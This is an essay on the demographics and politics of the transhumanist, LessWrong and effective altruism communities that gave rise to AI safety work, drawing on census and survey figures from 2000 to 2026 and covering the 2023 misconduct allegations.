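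On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, then called Sabine Stoeckel. The institute's own history, now on the website of its successor, MIRI, names the same three founders. One of the three was a woman, but this is too small a group to show anything about recruitment. Yudkowsky was mostly self-educated, so he acquired the technical training typical of the older circles in an unusual way.

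According to the Wikipedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Atkinses provided the institute's first funding, and its original purpose was to speed up the development of AI. Yudkowsky then became worried that AI might be dangerous, and from 2005 the institute concentrated on identifying and managing the risks. He must have begun to worry well before 2005, since he spoke about how to make a superintelligence friendly at the 2001 Extropian conference.

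In 2005 the institute also moved to Silicon Valley from Atlanta, where it had begun, so its Californian base was not simply inherited from the Extropians of Los Angeles and the Bay Area.

The SL4 mailing list covered transhumanism, superintelligent machines and threats to human survival. Later readers recall contributors such as Wei Dai, who debated with Yudkowsky there; Rolf Nelson, who proposed a way of deterring a hostile AI; and Justin Corwin, who reported on his "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to release it. All three are men, but a few names cannot establish the list's sex ratio, let alone its politics, because people remember contributors who wrote striking posts and forget those who wrote little or only read.

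There is better evidence on the institute's leadership at the end of the decade, because its president, Michael Vassar, stood for the Humanity+ board in January 2010. He had a degree in biochemistry and an MBA. He had worked on nanoscale technology at a US government laboratory, served as a Peace Corps volunteer in Kazakhstan and co-founded a music licensing firm. In his candidate's statement he said he had been involved with transhumanism as an amateur for more than a decade and had raised over $150,000 for the institute's 2007 Singularity Summit. He called the 2009 Summit, in New York, the largest transhumanist conference yet held.

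Vassar also described a new fellowship programme that brought in people, "primarily graduate students", to work on software and papers. As late as 2010, then, the head of the leading organisation on AI risk presented its newcomers as recruits to the transhumanist community, though he had a reason to do so, since he was asking transhumanists for their votes. The institute's funding, at least, reached well beyond California. Another candidate, Joel Pitt, a New Zealander with a doctorate in ecology, had received money from the institute to work on OpenCog, an open-source AI project.

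### The board dispute of 2009

In 2012 Hughes gave a hostile account of how the two branches met. He wrote that libertarians and Singularitarians, his term for those who put the coming singularity first, had launched a campaign in 2009 to take over the WTA's board. He said they pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman who led a project to build independent cities at sea. According to Hughes, they had since come to dominate the transhumanist community with the help of the investor Peter Thiel's philanthropy.

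Hughes lost influence in these events, and the election records only partly support his account. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections* (2008) lists the rules. Every member who had paid dues could vote. The five candidates with the most votes would serve two years, and the runners-up would fill one-year vacancies. Candidates were to send their statements to Hughes, the WTA's secretary.

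The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) lists the winners. Sonia Arrison, George Dvorsky, Ben Goertzel, Todd Huffman and Mike LaTorra won two-year seats, and Friedman, Jonas Lamis and Mike Treder won one-year seats. Half of the new directors (Dvorsky, Goertzel, LaTorra and Treder) had ties to the IEET, Hughes's own think tank. If the board followed its rules, Friedman received fewer votes than Dvorsky or LaTorra. There may well have been a libertarian campaign, but it did not remove Hughes's allies from the board in that election.

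Hughes's writing that autumn also did not suggest that his side had lost. In August, while still secretary, he welcomed Lightman as executive director in a press release that Clement (2009) passed on in *Alex Lightman Appointed Executive Director of Humanity+*. In October he wrote in IEET's *Stefano Vaj and the Complicated Politics of Italian Transhumanism* (2009) that the association still included progressives, libertarians, conservatives and people with no politics. He recalled that libertarians had long accused him of trying to turn it into a socialist organisation, and that one of them, Simon Young, had briefly tried to start an openly libertarian rival.

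In January 2010, IEET (2010) announced that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were leaving the Humanity+ board after eight years, although Dvorsky had another year to serve. Goertzel and LaTorra stayed, with Goertzel as the new chair. A commenter called it a formal "divorce" and hoped that Humanity+ would return to "radical and visionary futurism". The announcement's headline described IEET people stepping "down from and up to" the board. Organisations often use "stepping down" to cover a forced departure, so the wording doesn't rule out pressure. But Hughes had been moving his effort elsewhere for years. He had resigned as executive director of the WTA mainly to spend more time on the IEET, according to the blog post *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006).

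People on the other side described a disagreement about what the association was for. During the 2009 election, Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009), a post on a life-extension blog, complained that the association had become preoccupied with policy, government and control. The blogger preferred "suitably outrageous extremes, freedom, and getting things done directly", but granted that the moderate strategy appealed to many. A later post, *Humanity+ Board Elections Open*, approved of a "very different" and perhaps more energetic board. These preferences lean libertarian, which lends some support to Hughes's reading of the motives. They also show that a member could want new directors without prompting from a wealthy donor.

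The claim about Thiel's money is the weakest part of the story's explanation of the election. Weeks before the vote, Humanity+ could not pay its executive director and only hoped to raise money for some compensation later. Thiel financed the Singularity Institute and Friedman's sea-city project, so his money strengthened organisations that competed with the WTA for attention. That fits what Hughes says about the years after 2009, but it does not show that Thiel paid for control of the board.

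The old Extropians regained a leading place. Vita-More received the most votes in the 2012 board election, and Goertzel came second (IEET, *Vita-More and Goertzel re-elected to Humanity Plus Board*, 2012). Both were also fellows of the IEET, which congratulated them. By then the factions overlapped too much to divide cleanly into a winning right and a losing left.

### Which wing the concern about AI came from

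The Singularity Institute came from transhumanism's less politically mixed wing. Yudkowsky was a libertarian from the Extropian list, and the institute helped sponsor an Extropian conference within a year of its founding. Most of the later community around LessWrong grew out of this wing, so it would not be surprising if many of the site's early readers were libertarians.

Transhumanism also led to AI safety through the WTA. Bostrom chaired it when he wrote a paper on the ways humanity might go extinct, and he later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he set up a programme on global catastrophes. He too had come from the Extropian list, but the WTA was politically mixed and had warned of extinction from the start. This branch was smaller, more academic and based in England. Since both branches were overwhelmingly male, a different balance between them would have changed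 the politics and geography of AI safety far more than its sex ratio.

Belief in the singularity also extended beyond libertarians, although Hughes thought it suited them. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes (2013) reported that 58% of the radical leftists in his poll of the IEET's readers supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else. Four in ten technoprogressives were indifferent or opposed. Readers of a left-leaning think tank are an unusual sample, and the survey left "singularitarianism" so vague that only about half of those who supported it expected a sudden cataclysm by 2050. The readers agreed more about danger, and every political group among them wanted the IEET to give global catastrophic risks a higher priority.

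## LessWrong and the rationalists, 2009 to 2026

In LessWrong's first year, its readers were even more heavily male than the Extropians had been. Scott Alexander's first census, in spring 2009, drew 166 people, of whom about 3%, or roughly five, were women. When he repeated it in 2011, 1,090 people responded and 8.4% were women. Alexander noted that the share had tripled but still called the results "abysmally male-dominated".

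Later organisers kept many of his questions, so the censuses can be compared across years. The table leaves out the small 2017 and 2020 censuses. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Year | Respondents | Male | In the US | In computing | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 89.2% | – | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 89.2% | 54.9% | 38.4% | 30.3% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 88.8% | 54.7% | 40.3% | 26.7% |
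| 2014 | 1,503 | 87.2% | 54.7% | 41.6% | 25.2% |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 83.7% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 186 | 88.5% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 33.9% |
| 2023 | 558 | 89.3% | 49.6% | 56.5% | 25.2% |
| 2024 | 279 | 91.6% | 49.3% | 57.7% | 27.5% |

"Computing" combines programming and other practical work, academic computer science, and AI. Alexander calculated his percentages from all respondents, while the figures from 2016 on include only people who answered the question. Leaving out blanks and unusual answers would raise his figures by up to about two points.

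The organiser opened another census in December 2025 and planned to close it on 8 January 2026 and write up the results later that month (*2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, 2025). He also invited people who considered themselves only "rationalist adjacent", partly because they would make a good comparison group.

### Ten years apart

The recent censuses are too small for reliable year-by-year comparisons. Comparing pooled results from the three censuses of 2012 to 2014 with those from the three of 2022 to 2024 gives steadier figures, although some people answered more than once.

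Men were 89% of those who gave their sex in the earlier period and 90% in the later one. Libertarians were 27% in both periods. The share of Americans fell from 55% to 50%, and the share in computing rose from 40% to 57%.

Most of the readers had changed over this period, and turnover was high from the beginning. Alexander estimated that only about 500 of his 1,200 respondents in 2012 had taken the census the year before. Of the 2024 respondents who said how long they had been in the community, 78% had been there for ten years or less. The share of men stayed high despite this turnover because the site kept attracting new readers who were as likely to be men as the old ones.

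AI accounted for more than three quarters of the growth in the share of respondents in computing between 2014 and 2024. In *2014 Survey Results*, 2.8% of respondents worked on or studied AI, compared with 15.4% in 2024. Practical computing grew by only five percentage points, and physics shrank from 4.3% to 1.5%. The average age of respondents also rose from about 28 to 32, and the share who were students fell from 37% to 19%.

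Early LessWrong readers were less focused on AI than the site's later reputation might suggest. In 2014, 16% of readers surveyed chose hostile AI as the catastrophe most likely to kill most of humanity, while 21% chose an engineered pandemic. Ten years later, 24% of those who answered considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, and another 29% chose "sorta". Some of the increase in AI workers among readers presumably reflects the growth of the AI industry, since a site with so many programmers would have gained AI workers even if it had never discussed the risks.

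Most readers came from English-speaking countries throughout the period. English was the first language of 67% of respondents in 2012 and of 71% of those who answered in 2023. Some smaller countries had more respondents relative to population than the United States. In 2013 Finland had one respondent for every 155,000 inhabitants, more than twice the American rate, and in 2014 New Zealand, Finland and Australia all ranked above the United States. These countries had few respondents (Finland had 35 in 2013), so one active local group could have moved a country up the ranking.

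The site also became somewhat less white. White non-Hispanic people made up 86% of respondents in 2014 and 78% in 2024. Very few respondents were Black in any census, with four in 2011 and four in 2024.

### How to count the women

In the 2023 census, 58 people (10.7%) were female by sex at birth. Of the 542 people who gave their gender, 84 (15.5%) were women, of whom 52 were cisgender and 32 transgender.

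Another 29 respondents were non-binary and 15 chose "other", so 128 of the 542, or 23.6%, did not identify as men. The same census therefore supports both the claim that nine in ten LessWrong readers are male and the claim that about three in four are men.

If people answered the questions about sex and gender consistently, most of the transgender and non-binary respondents to LessWrong's 2023 survey were male at birth. Of the 58 respondents who were female at birth, 52 were cisgender women and three were transgender men. That leaves three, so at least 41 of the 44 respondents who were non-binary or chose "other" were male at birth.

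The trend in women's share of LessWrong survey respondents also depends on whether transgender women are counted separately. Cisgender women were 8.9% of respondents in 2012, 10.0% in 2014, 9.8% in 2022, 9.6% in 2023 and 6.6% in 2024. The 2024 figure is based on only 18 people, so the fall could easily be chance. Transgender women rose from 1.3% in 2012 to 5.9% in 2023, then were 5.1% in 2024. Women's combined share therefore grew by about half between 2012 and 2023, while the share of cisgender women barely changed.

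The 2011 figure doesn't exactly match either series. That year's results had a separate category for "transexual" alongside male and female, so the figure of 8.4% women probably excludes some or all transgender women.

Only the 2016 census, which recruited unusually widely, stands out, with 16% of respondents female at birth. The share of women may have been lower among heavy users. A commenter on *2012 survey results* found that women made up 7.4% of the 107 respondents with the most karma (points users earn when others vote for their posts), compared with 10.1% of all respondents. That is about eight women instead of the expected eleven, a difference too small to mean much.

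### Liberals who dislike authority

Libertarians made up about a third of LessWrong in 2011, compared with the 56% who chose libertarian or anarchist labels in the Extropian poll of 2002. Liberals were the largest group on LessWrong at 34.5%, slightly ahead of libertarians, and socialists made up 26.6%. Conservatives never exceeded 5%.

Changes in the survey question make divisions within the left hard to track. In 2014 Alexander renamed the "Socialist" option "Social Democratic" but kept its description. Its share rose from 31% to 39%, the liberal share fell by almost the same amount, and the libertarian share barely moved. The apparent swing from liberalism to social democracy happened only because people preferred the new word.

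The census also asked for more precise political labels. In 2014, 12.8% of respondents described themselves as left-libertarian and 10.9% as plain libertarian, so many who chose "libertarian" from the short list may not have been free-market purists. In 2012, 476 people reported their scores on the Political Compass, an online test that scores people from –10 to 10 on an economic scale and a social scale. The averages were –2.4 on the economic scale, which is moderately left-wing, and –5.0 on the social scale, which is strongly anti-authoritarian, and they help explain how liberals and libertarians could share a website for so long.

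In 2022 "libertarian" was briefly the most common political label. Answers to other questions suggest that that year's respondents really were further to the right on economics. On a scale from 1 (taxes should be lower) to 5 (higher), the average fell from 3.1 in 2014 to 2.7 in *2022 survey results*. Support for a higher minimum wage fell from 3.2 to 2.8, while support for a basic income and for open immigration hardly changed. The mistake in the 2022 list of political labels could not have affected the questions about taxes and wages.

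In early 2024 the organiser restricted the figures to the United States to see whether American readers accounted for the site's libertarians. He found a larger share of social democrats and a smaller share of libertarians than in the full sample, and was surprised enough to check his query for an error.

### The larger Astral Codex Ten survey

Alexander has run much larger surveys on his blog, Slate Star Codex, later renamed Astral Codex Ten. The survey drew 649 responses in 2014 and more than 8,000 in 2019. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 responses, over twenty times as many as the LessWrong census received a few months earlier. Alexander emails every subscriber about his survey, while LessWrong readers have to notice a post about theirs.

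The audiences of LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten overlap a good deal. Of the people who took the 2022 LessWrong census, 88 (48%) had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey. They made up about 1% of the blog's 7,341 respondents.

Alexander's write-up of the 2025 survey concentrates on opinions and leaves most of the demographics to the data. Trump's favourability among readers had risen from 4.3% to 7.4% in a year, and Alexander joked about this at his readers' expense. He was surprised that 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first shoplifting offence, because his comment section regularly demanded harsher punishment for criminals. The most visible commenters can evidently be a poor guide to the rationalists' politics.

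About 5,500 respondents let Alexander publish their answers. To protect their identities, he grouped ages into ten-year bands, removed detailed ethnicity and some political questions, and dropped every country with fewer than ten respondents. The public file is therefore more useful for studying respondents' sex than their ethnicity or their distribution outside the largest countries.

The LessWrong census organiser later used this file to compare rationalists with American adults, using the 2024 General Social Survey. The average respondent to that survey was 50, and the blog's readers were much younger. They were also more educated, more often students and less often retired, and far fewer were Black. Most of the blog's readers were men, and the organiser thought a share between 80% and 90% matched what he had seen at meetups.

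He warned readers to be suspicious of the details. An AI model had written most of the code for the analysis, and he was new to working that way. He used the blog's readers to represent all rationalists. At the model's suggestion, he compressed one survey's ten-point political scale to seven points to match the other's, which he called statistically unsound. One chart seemed to show that rationalists worried less about AI than the public did, but the public was answering a question about lost jobs, while the blog's readers were answering one about human extinction.

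He may also have used the raw General Social Survey answers, without the weights that correct for who responds. That would explain why the figures for men and women were further from an even split than he expected, and why 17.6% of respondents were Black, a higher share than in the American population. The comparison is too rough to measure small differences, but it does show that rationalists are much younger and more male than Americans in general, since no weighting could remove gaps that large.

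### How people found LessWrong

In 2023, 28.5% of respondents had found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan novel about a scientifically minded Harry. Another 16.3% came from Alexander's blog, 11.1% through friends, 9.6% from other blogs, and 4.0% from effective altruism sites.

| How people found the site | 2011 | 2014 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
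| The Harry Potter novel | 18.0% | 25.6% | 28.5% | 21.9% |
| A friend | 11.1% | 13.2% | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| A search engine | 8.8% | 7.6% | 7.5% | 8.5% |

Yudkowsky's novel was still bringing people into the community long after he finished it. In 2023, it was the most common route for people who had been in the community for five years or less, at 21.5%. By 2024, Alexander's blog had narrowly overtaken it among the newest readers, with nine people to eight.

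Early blog referrals give a better idea of where LessWrong's readers came from. In 2011 the largest source was the blog Common Sense Atheism, which sent 18 people, followed by Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and start-up founders, which sent 11. Both were still near the top in 2014. Only one respondent in 2011 had heard of LessWrong in a class. Such referrals tend to bring in people interested in programming or atheism, even if nobody intends it.

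Friends brought in so few people that personal networks cannot explain much of the readership's makeup. Networks may matter more after people join. In the 2024 census, 34 of 268 respondents (13%) had found a job or an employee through the community, and another 6% thought it might have played a part. People who want jobs through the community have an extra reason to stay and to take the census, so the share among all readers is probably lower.

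The novel slightly widened the audience. In 2012, 14% of the people it had brought in were women, compared with about 9% of everyone else, calculated from Alexander's totals. Alexander called the difference minor, and without the novel's readers the overall share of women would have been only about one point lower. The later organiser thought the novel had reached people who would never have read *Overcoming Bias*, the blog by the economics professor Robin Hanson where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong existed. He doubted that more fan fiction would repeat the effect, because Harry Potter had probably already brought in most of the people it could.

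### The argument about women

Yudkowsky raised the shortage of women in a 2009 post on gender and rationality. He argued that the rules of sound reasoning are the same for both sexes, so something else must explain why a community devoted to them was overwhelmingly male. Readers have disagreed about the explanation since then.

Some were optimistic after the 2011 census. One reader, replying to a suggestion he summed up as "flirt-to-convert", wrote that there were easier ways to attract women and that the new figures showed progress. He pointed out that several bloggers who wrote against sexism had taken an interest in the site. One of them, Ozymandias, later used the name Ozy and helped Alexander analyse the 2013 and 2014 censuses. But the reader could not tell how much of the remaining gender gap came from sexism on LessWrong, sexism elsewhere or innate differences between men and women.

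The share of women rose from 3% to 8.4%, but the 3% was about five women in a very small sample. In most censuses since, the share of respondents who were female at birth has stayed near 10%.

In 2012 and 2013, women who used LessWrong posted accounts of their experiences. Like the notes that women sent Kathryn Aegis in the 1990s, these accounts cannot show how common such experiences were, and women who had already given up on the site were the least likely to contribute.

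In the 2011 census, a third of the men were single and looking for a partner, compared with 19% of the women. With more than ten men for every woman overall, there were about 18 single men looking for a partner for every single woman doing the same. This imbalance could have caused some friction. Even if nearly all of those men behaved well, a woman who came for the discussions could expect a lot of attention she had not asked for. The census had no question about whether women had experienced this or been put off by it.

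Another explanation is that the site's subjects appealed less to women. The censuses offer some direct evidence for this. In 2011 men gave an average probability of 25% that someone now alive would reach the age of 1,000, and women gave 9%. A year later the averages were 24% and 10.5%, and Alexander found that women were also more sceptical of the other beliefs he grouped under science fiction, including cryonics. The women were no more religious than the men, since both sexes put the probability of God at about 6%.

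The women who read LessWrong shared its atheism but had more doubts about its transhumanism. Other women with similar doubts may have read a few posts about cryonics and left, but the census surveyed only women who had stayed, so it cannot show how many left. The explanation also does not account for the period after 2014, when many readers arrived for other reasons and the share of women stayed about the same.

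Readers argued separately about the transgender respondents to the 2012 census, who included 16 transgender women and three transgender men. One reader was struck that transgender women were more than a tenth of everyone who identified as a woman. Another compared the ratio of transgender women to transgender men with the site's overall sex ratio and found no significant difference. He suggested, with little confidence, that interest in LessWrong might depend more on a person's sex at birth, or on how other people had treated them as a child, than on the gender they identified with.

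A third reader replied that it was more complicated, because children who break the rules for their sex are often punished and many transgender people therefore learn early to suppress some of their interests. On this view, a transgender woman might have taken up programming partly because it was an acceptable hobby for a boy. The numbers in 2023 were much larger, with 32 transgender women and three transgender men, and they show the same pattern. They don't settle the dispute, because nearly everyone who was male at birth was also raised as a boy, so biology and upbringing would predict the same result.

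Readers' general opinions of feminism were fairly warm, averaging 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 in 2013, 3.7 in 2014 and 3.4 in 2022. They were less willing to treat an unequal sex ratio as evidence of unfairness. In 2023 the organiser asked whether gender ratios in incomes and occupations showed that a great deal of sexism remained, and the average answer was 2.8, slightly towards disagreement.

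## Effective altruism, 2014 to 2026

In the first survey of effective altruists, in 2014, 39% of respondents said they had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, more than through any other source. By 2024 that share had fallen below 10%, and personal contacts (17.9%) and 80,000 Hours (15.8%), which advises people on how to do good with their careers, were both more common sources. The 2014 figure is probably too high, because some major EA organisations did not share the survey that year. But a fall this large suggests that EA had begun to recruit people whom the rationalists had not reached.

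Most effective altruists did not join because of AI. In 2015 global poverty was clearly the top cause among survey respondents. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 1,944 people said whether they had changed causes since joining, and 42% had. Of those who named their old cause, 57% had moved away from global poverty. Slightly more than half of the switchers now favoured protecting the long-term future, which includes AI risk. Career advice also had an effect. People who had come to effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, which encouraged careers in AI safety, had 1.9 times the odds of giving AI a higher priority.

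By the 2024 survey, AI risk had caught up with global health and poverty. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss 2025) reports that about 70% of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority. Slightly more respondents called AI risk the top priority (35%) than global health and poverty (30%).

### Sex and ethnicity

The think tank Rethink Priorities now conducts the survey. *EA Survey 2024* has the latest full results, based on 2,078 responses, and the organisers planned the next full survey for 2026. The table uses their figures, with 95% confidence intervals for men. Dashes mark missing figures.

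| Year | Men | Interval for men | Women | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75.9% | 73.1–78.8 | 22.5% | – |
| 2015 | 73.8% | 71.8–75.8 | 24.2% | – |
| 2017 | 71.8% | 69.2–74.5 | 26.1% | 88.5% |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 66.1–69.7 | 29.8% | 83.4% |
| 2019 | 70.2% | 68.2–72.2 | 27.5% | 80.5% |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 68.3–72.8 | 26.5% | 81.5% |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 64.6–67.9 | 29.3% | 78.0% |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 66.7–70.9 | 26.3% | 75.0% |

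The share of men fell between 2014 and 2018 by more than chance can explain. The organisers consider the 2014 survey hard to compare with later ones, but the intervals for 2015 and 2018 do not overlap either. Since 2018 there has been no clear trend.

Most recently, however, women's share fell by 3.0 percentage points between 2022 and 2024. The margin of error for that difference is about 2.5 points, so the fall would be just large enough to be statistically significant in a random sample. But the number of respondents also dropped by about 40% between the two surveys, so the change may reflect who stopped answering.

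The decline in the share of white respondents is more certain. In 2018 the interval was 81.9% to 84.8%, and in 2024 it was 73.0% to 77.0%. Part of the decline could come from how the organisers count people of mixed ethnicity, since their original report on 2020 gave 75.9% for people who chose only "white", well below the figure in the table. But even if everyone of mixed ethnicity in 2024 were counted as white, the total would be 79.9%, still below the 2018 interval.

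EA is still mostly male, but much less so than LessWrong, where about nine in ten respondents are male by birth and about three in four identify as men. How people find the movement explains only a small part of EA's remaining imbalance. Of those surveyed in 2024, 7.7% of men and 3.6% of women had first heard of EA through LessWrong. Because men far outnumbered women overall, women made up only about 15% of the men and women who came that way. They were about 12% of those who came through Astral Codex Ten, compared with 34% for 80,000 Hours and 39% for personal contacts. But few people came through the rationalist sites, and excluding those who did would raise women's share of the men and women in the survey only from 28% to about 30%.

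### Politics and place

Effective altruists differ from the founders more in politics than in sex ratio. In 2024, 70% of EA respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right. Another 7.3% were libertarian, compared with more than a quarter of LessWrong respondents that year. In the Extropian poll of 2002, 56% were libertarian or anarchist.

Between 2022 and 2024 the left shrank and the centre-left grew. One reader suspected that leftists had quit over the movement's scandals, so the organisers looked at people they could identify in both surveys. Of the 2022 leftists, 77% did not reappear in 2024, slightly more than the 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre. Among the 228 leftists who did reappear, 61 had moved to the centre-left, while only seven of 292 people had moved from the centre-left to the left. Some leftists had evidently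 become more moderate, and there was little sign that leftists had quit at an unusual rate. Libertarians were no more likely to disappear than the others.

The movement has also become less concentrated in California. Rethink Priorities found 9% of survey respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area and 7% in London in 2018, and 6.3% and 5.6% in 2020. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024: Geography* reports 5.7% in the Bay Area and 6.7% in London. London's lead is small enough to be chance, but the Bay Area's decline since 2018 is too large for that, though it could reflect less promotion of the survey by local organisers. Most respondents live outside the major hubs. Americans made up 34.4% of respondents in 2024, down from 39% in 2020, and 13.5% lived in Britain.

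EA's concern about AI had a strong base outside the United States. Forty-one percent of British respondents put themselves in the highest category of engagement, compared with 24% of Americans, and in Oxford the figure was 72%. British respondents also favored longtermist causes slightly more than Americans did. These causes aim to protect the far future, for example by reducing AI risk.

Data on occupation are less complete. In 2024 the most common career strategies were research (18.5%) and earning to give (15%), which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. A member of the survey team estimated, from a quick look at the 2018 and 2019 data, that about half of respondents had studied computer science. If that is roughly right, people in EA differed from the earlier profile in politics and geography, but many still had a technical education.

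### Who puts AI first

The movement is 26% women, but the people who go from it into AI safety could be much more heavily male if it was mostly the men who cared about AI. The surveys have tested this four times, with different methods.

In 2019, men rated AI risk higher than women did, while women gave higher ratings to global poverty, mental health, animal welfare and climate change. When respondents had to choose a single broad cause, men leaned towards the long-term future, while global poverty was the most popular choice among women. Rethink Charity also fitted statistical models to compare people who were otherwise alike. In these models, LessWrong members had 2.5 times the odds of putting AI at the top (interval 1.8 to 3.4). Being male was not among the largest predictors for AI, though it was for climate change, which men were less likely to prioritise. The models, which included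 sex, politics and memberships, explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in people's ratings.

In *EA Survey 2020*, Moss found no difference between the sexes in support for longtermist causes among the more engaged respondents. But at every level of engagement, women and non-binary people supported near-term causes, such as global poverty, more than men did.

The 2022 survey received about 3,000 responses on causes. In *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, Elsey and Moss found that men, white respondents and younger people were more likely to prefer longtermist causes to near-term ones, after controlling for engagement and several other traits. Men's preference was partly due to their lower ratings of global poverty and mental health. Men were also more willing to support projects with a low chance of a very large success, and more likely to think that the far future matters most. People who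 held these views tended to rate AI risk highly, which may help explain the gender gap.

By 2024 the gender gap in support for longtermist causes was small. When Pedersen and Moss asked people to divide EA's resources among broad causes, being a man was only marginally associated with giving more to longtermist ones. Engagement with EA was a much stronger predictor. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% of the total to longtermist causes, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7%.

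Effective altruists who put AI first are therefore probably somewhat more male than the others. The later results hold engagement constant, which helps to show whether sex itself affects people's opinions but is less useful for predicting who will enter AI safety. If men are also more engaged, or more often come from LessWrong, the group that favours AI will contain more men than the adjusted figures suggest.

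Engagement is an awkward measure because, as one reader pointed out, the scale gives credit for working at EA organisations. Someone who spends a career on global health outside the movement can look less committed than someone with an AI safety job. Part of the link between engagement and AI may therefore come from where the jobs are.

It is harder to say whether the people who prioritise AI are more technical. The 2019 analysts included field of study in one exploratory analysis, and found that people's priorities were more closely related to how active they were in the EA community than to what they had studied. This is weak evidence against a purely technical explanation. The 2024 models did not include field of study.

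### The allegations of 2023

In February 2023 TIME published the accounts of seven women connected to EA who alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Its reporter interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Much of the alleged abuse took place in the Bay Area, and some in three other states and abroad. The women partly blamed the movement, citing its shortage of women, its overlap with the rationalists, the popularity of polyamory and the fact that the same few men could be colleagues and housemates and also control access to jobs.

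TIME checked the accounts against messages and documents, and with people the women had told at the time. These checks make it more likely that the women were reporting honestly, but they are not a finding by a court or an investigator. In the case TIME described at greatest length, two women accused the male co-leader of a shared house in San Francisco where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. He denied both allegations. The police confirmed that the women had filed reports but would not say what action they had taken in response.

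In *A statement and an apology* (2023), the man described in one paragraph of the TIME article accepted responsibility. He wrote about attraction, power and his own blind spots, and hoped to keep others from causing harm in similar ways.

Bloomberg followed in March with an investigation of the Bay Area's rationalist circles, quoted in *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg News*. One woman told Bloomberg that she had heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, and that her peers treated such misconduct as a minor flaw compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later dated an AI researcher in the community, accused him of misconduct and reported him to the San Francisco police.

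Not all the women blamed EA in particular. In *Why I spoke to TIME magazine*, Lucretia retold her story without what she considered the media's distortions. She included advice for women who start companies or do AI research in Silicon Valley, which she said could be a brutal place for them. Julia Wise, who handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that supports the movement, asked TIME how anyone could tell an EA problem from a Bay Area one.

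### What CEA did

CEA had started to look into women's experiences before the TIME article, after two women wrote about theirs on the EA Forum in late 2022. *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women* (Low, Oak and Grabowski, 2023) describes a plan to collect survey data, feedback from conferences and past complaints. The team later added interviews and a review of research on other communities, wrote a long internal document, and shared recommendations with EA organisations and groups. No public version appeared, for what a team member called bureaucratic reasons, so outsiders cannot check the findings.

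Readers of Catherine Low's post asked whether CEA would be more lenient with people whose work it valued. The team replied that it would not want anyone at its events if it had good reason to believe they had committed a serious offence such as assault, however valuable their work. It had made about five exceptions in seven years and thousands of applications, for instance when the victim feared that a ban would put them in more danger. If a complaint was minor or poorly documented and the organisers thought the person's attendance would be very valuable, the team might talk to the person about their behaviour instead of recommending that they be kept out. The team also changed some wording on its website that had seemed to treat people's safety mainly as a means to greater impact.

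In December 2023, *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment* (Moss, 2023) announced a separate survey, requested by CEA and focused mainly on sexual harassment.

A later complaint concerned CEA's own office. Fran (2026), who had worked there, writes in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* that a colleague circulated a document containing a sexualised description of a rape Fran had suffered outside work and speculation about Fran's mental health. Fran also discusses two independent legal reviews and a final settlement, so this case went through a more formal process than most of those in TIME, though the account is Fran's own.

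### Is EA worse than elsewhere?

Wise told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. CEA counted about 19 cases of interpersonal harm in one year, and Young (2026), in *EA sexual harassment*, judged that three to six of them clearly involved sexual misconduct. In a community of thousands, that is a lower rate than students report to universities. Young concluded that the evidence does not show that EA is unusually bad.

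The comparison has a serious weakness, which Young partly acknowledges. Anonymous workplace surveys find far more harassment than official complaints do, because most people who are harassed never file a complaint. Students also have a designated office to complain to, whereas someone harassed at a party in a group house may not think of going to CEA. Several of the women in TIME described pressure to keep quiet. A low number of complaints could reflect little misconduct or little trust in the complaints process, so it cannot show whether EA is better than other places or, as some of its members believe, worse.

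### Are women leaving?

In the 2024 survey, women made up a larger share of people who had joined EA recently than of those who had joined earlier. The organisers suggested that EA may have become better at recruiting women, or that women may leave sooner than men. One survey is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

*History of diversity efforts and trends in EA* (Wise, 2025) describes efforts to recruit and support women, including mentoring programmes, travel grants, special meetups and changes to hiring, such as anonymous applications. Women's share of the movement grew until 2018 and has since been flat or slightly down. If recruitment were the whole explanation, the share should have kept growing as newer cohorts replaced older ones. The trend since 2018 is what one would expect if women were joining at a steady rate and leaving faster than men. Women who stay might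 also stop answering the survey sooner than men, which would produce the same pattern.

There is little direct evidence on retention by gender. Peter Wildeford estimated from earlier surveys that about 60% of effective altruists were still involved after four or five years, but that figure does not separate men from women. In 2024 men rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.24 out of 10, compared with 6.88 for everyone else. Men also thought it slightly more likely that they would still be involved in three years (5.58 compared with 5.41, on a scale where 7 meant certain). Both differences remained after controlling for engagement and other traits. They are small, but people who had already left because they were unhappy were unlikely to be in the sample.

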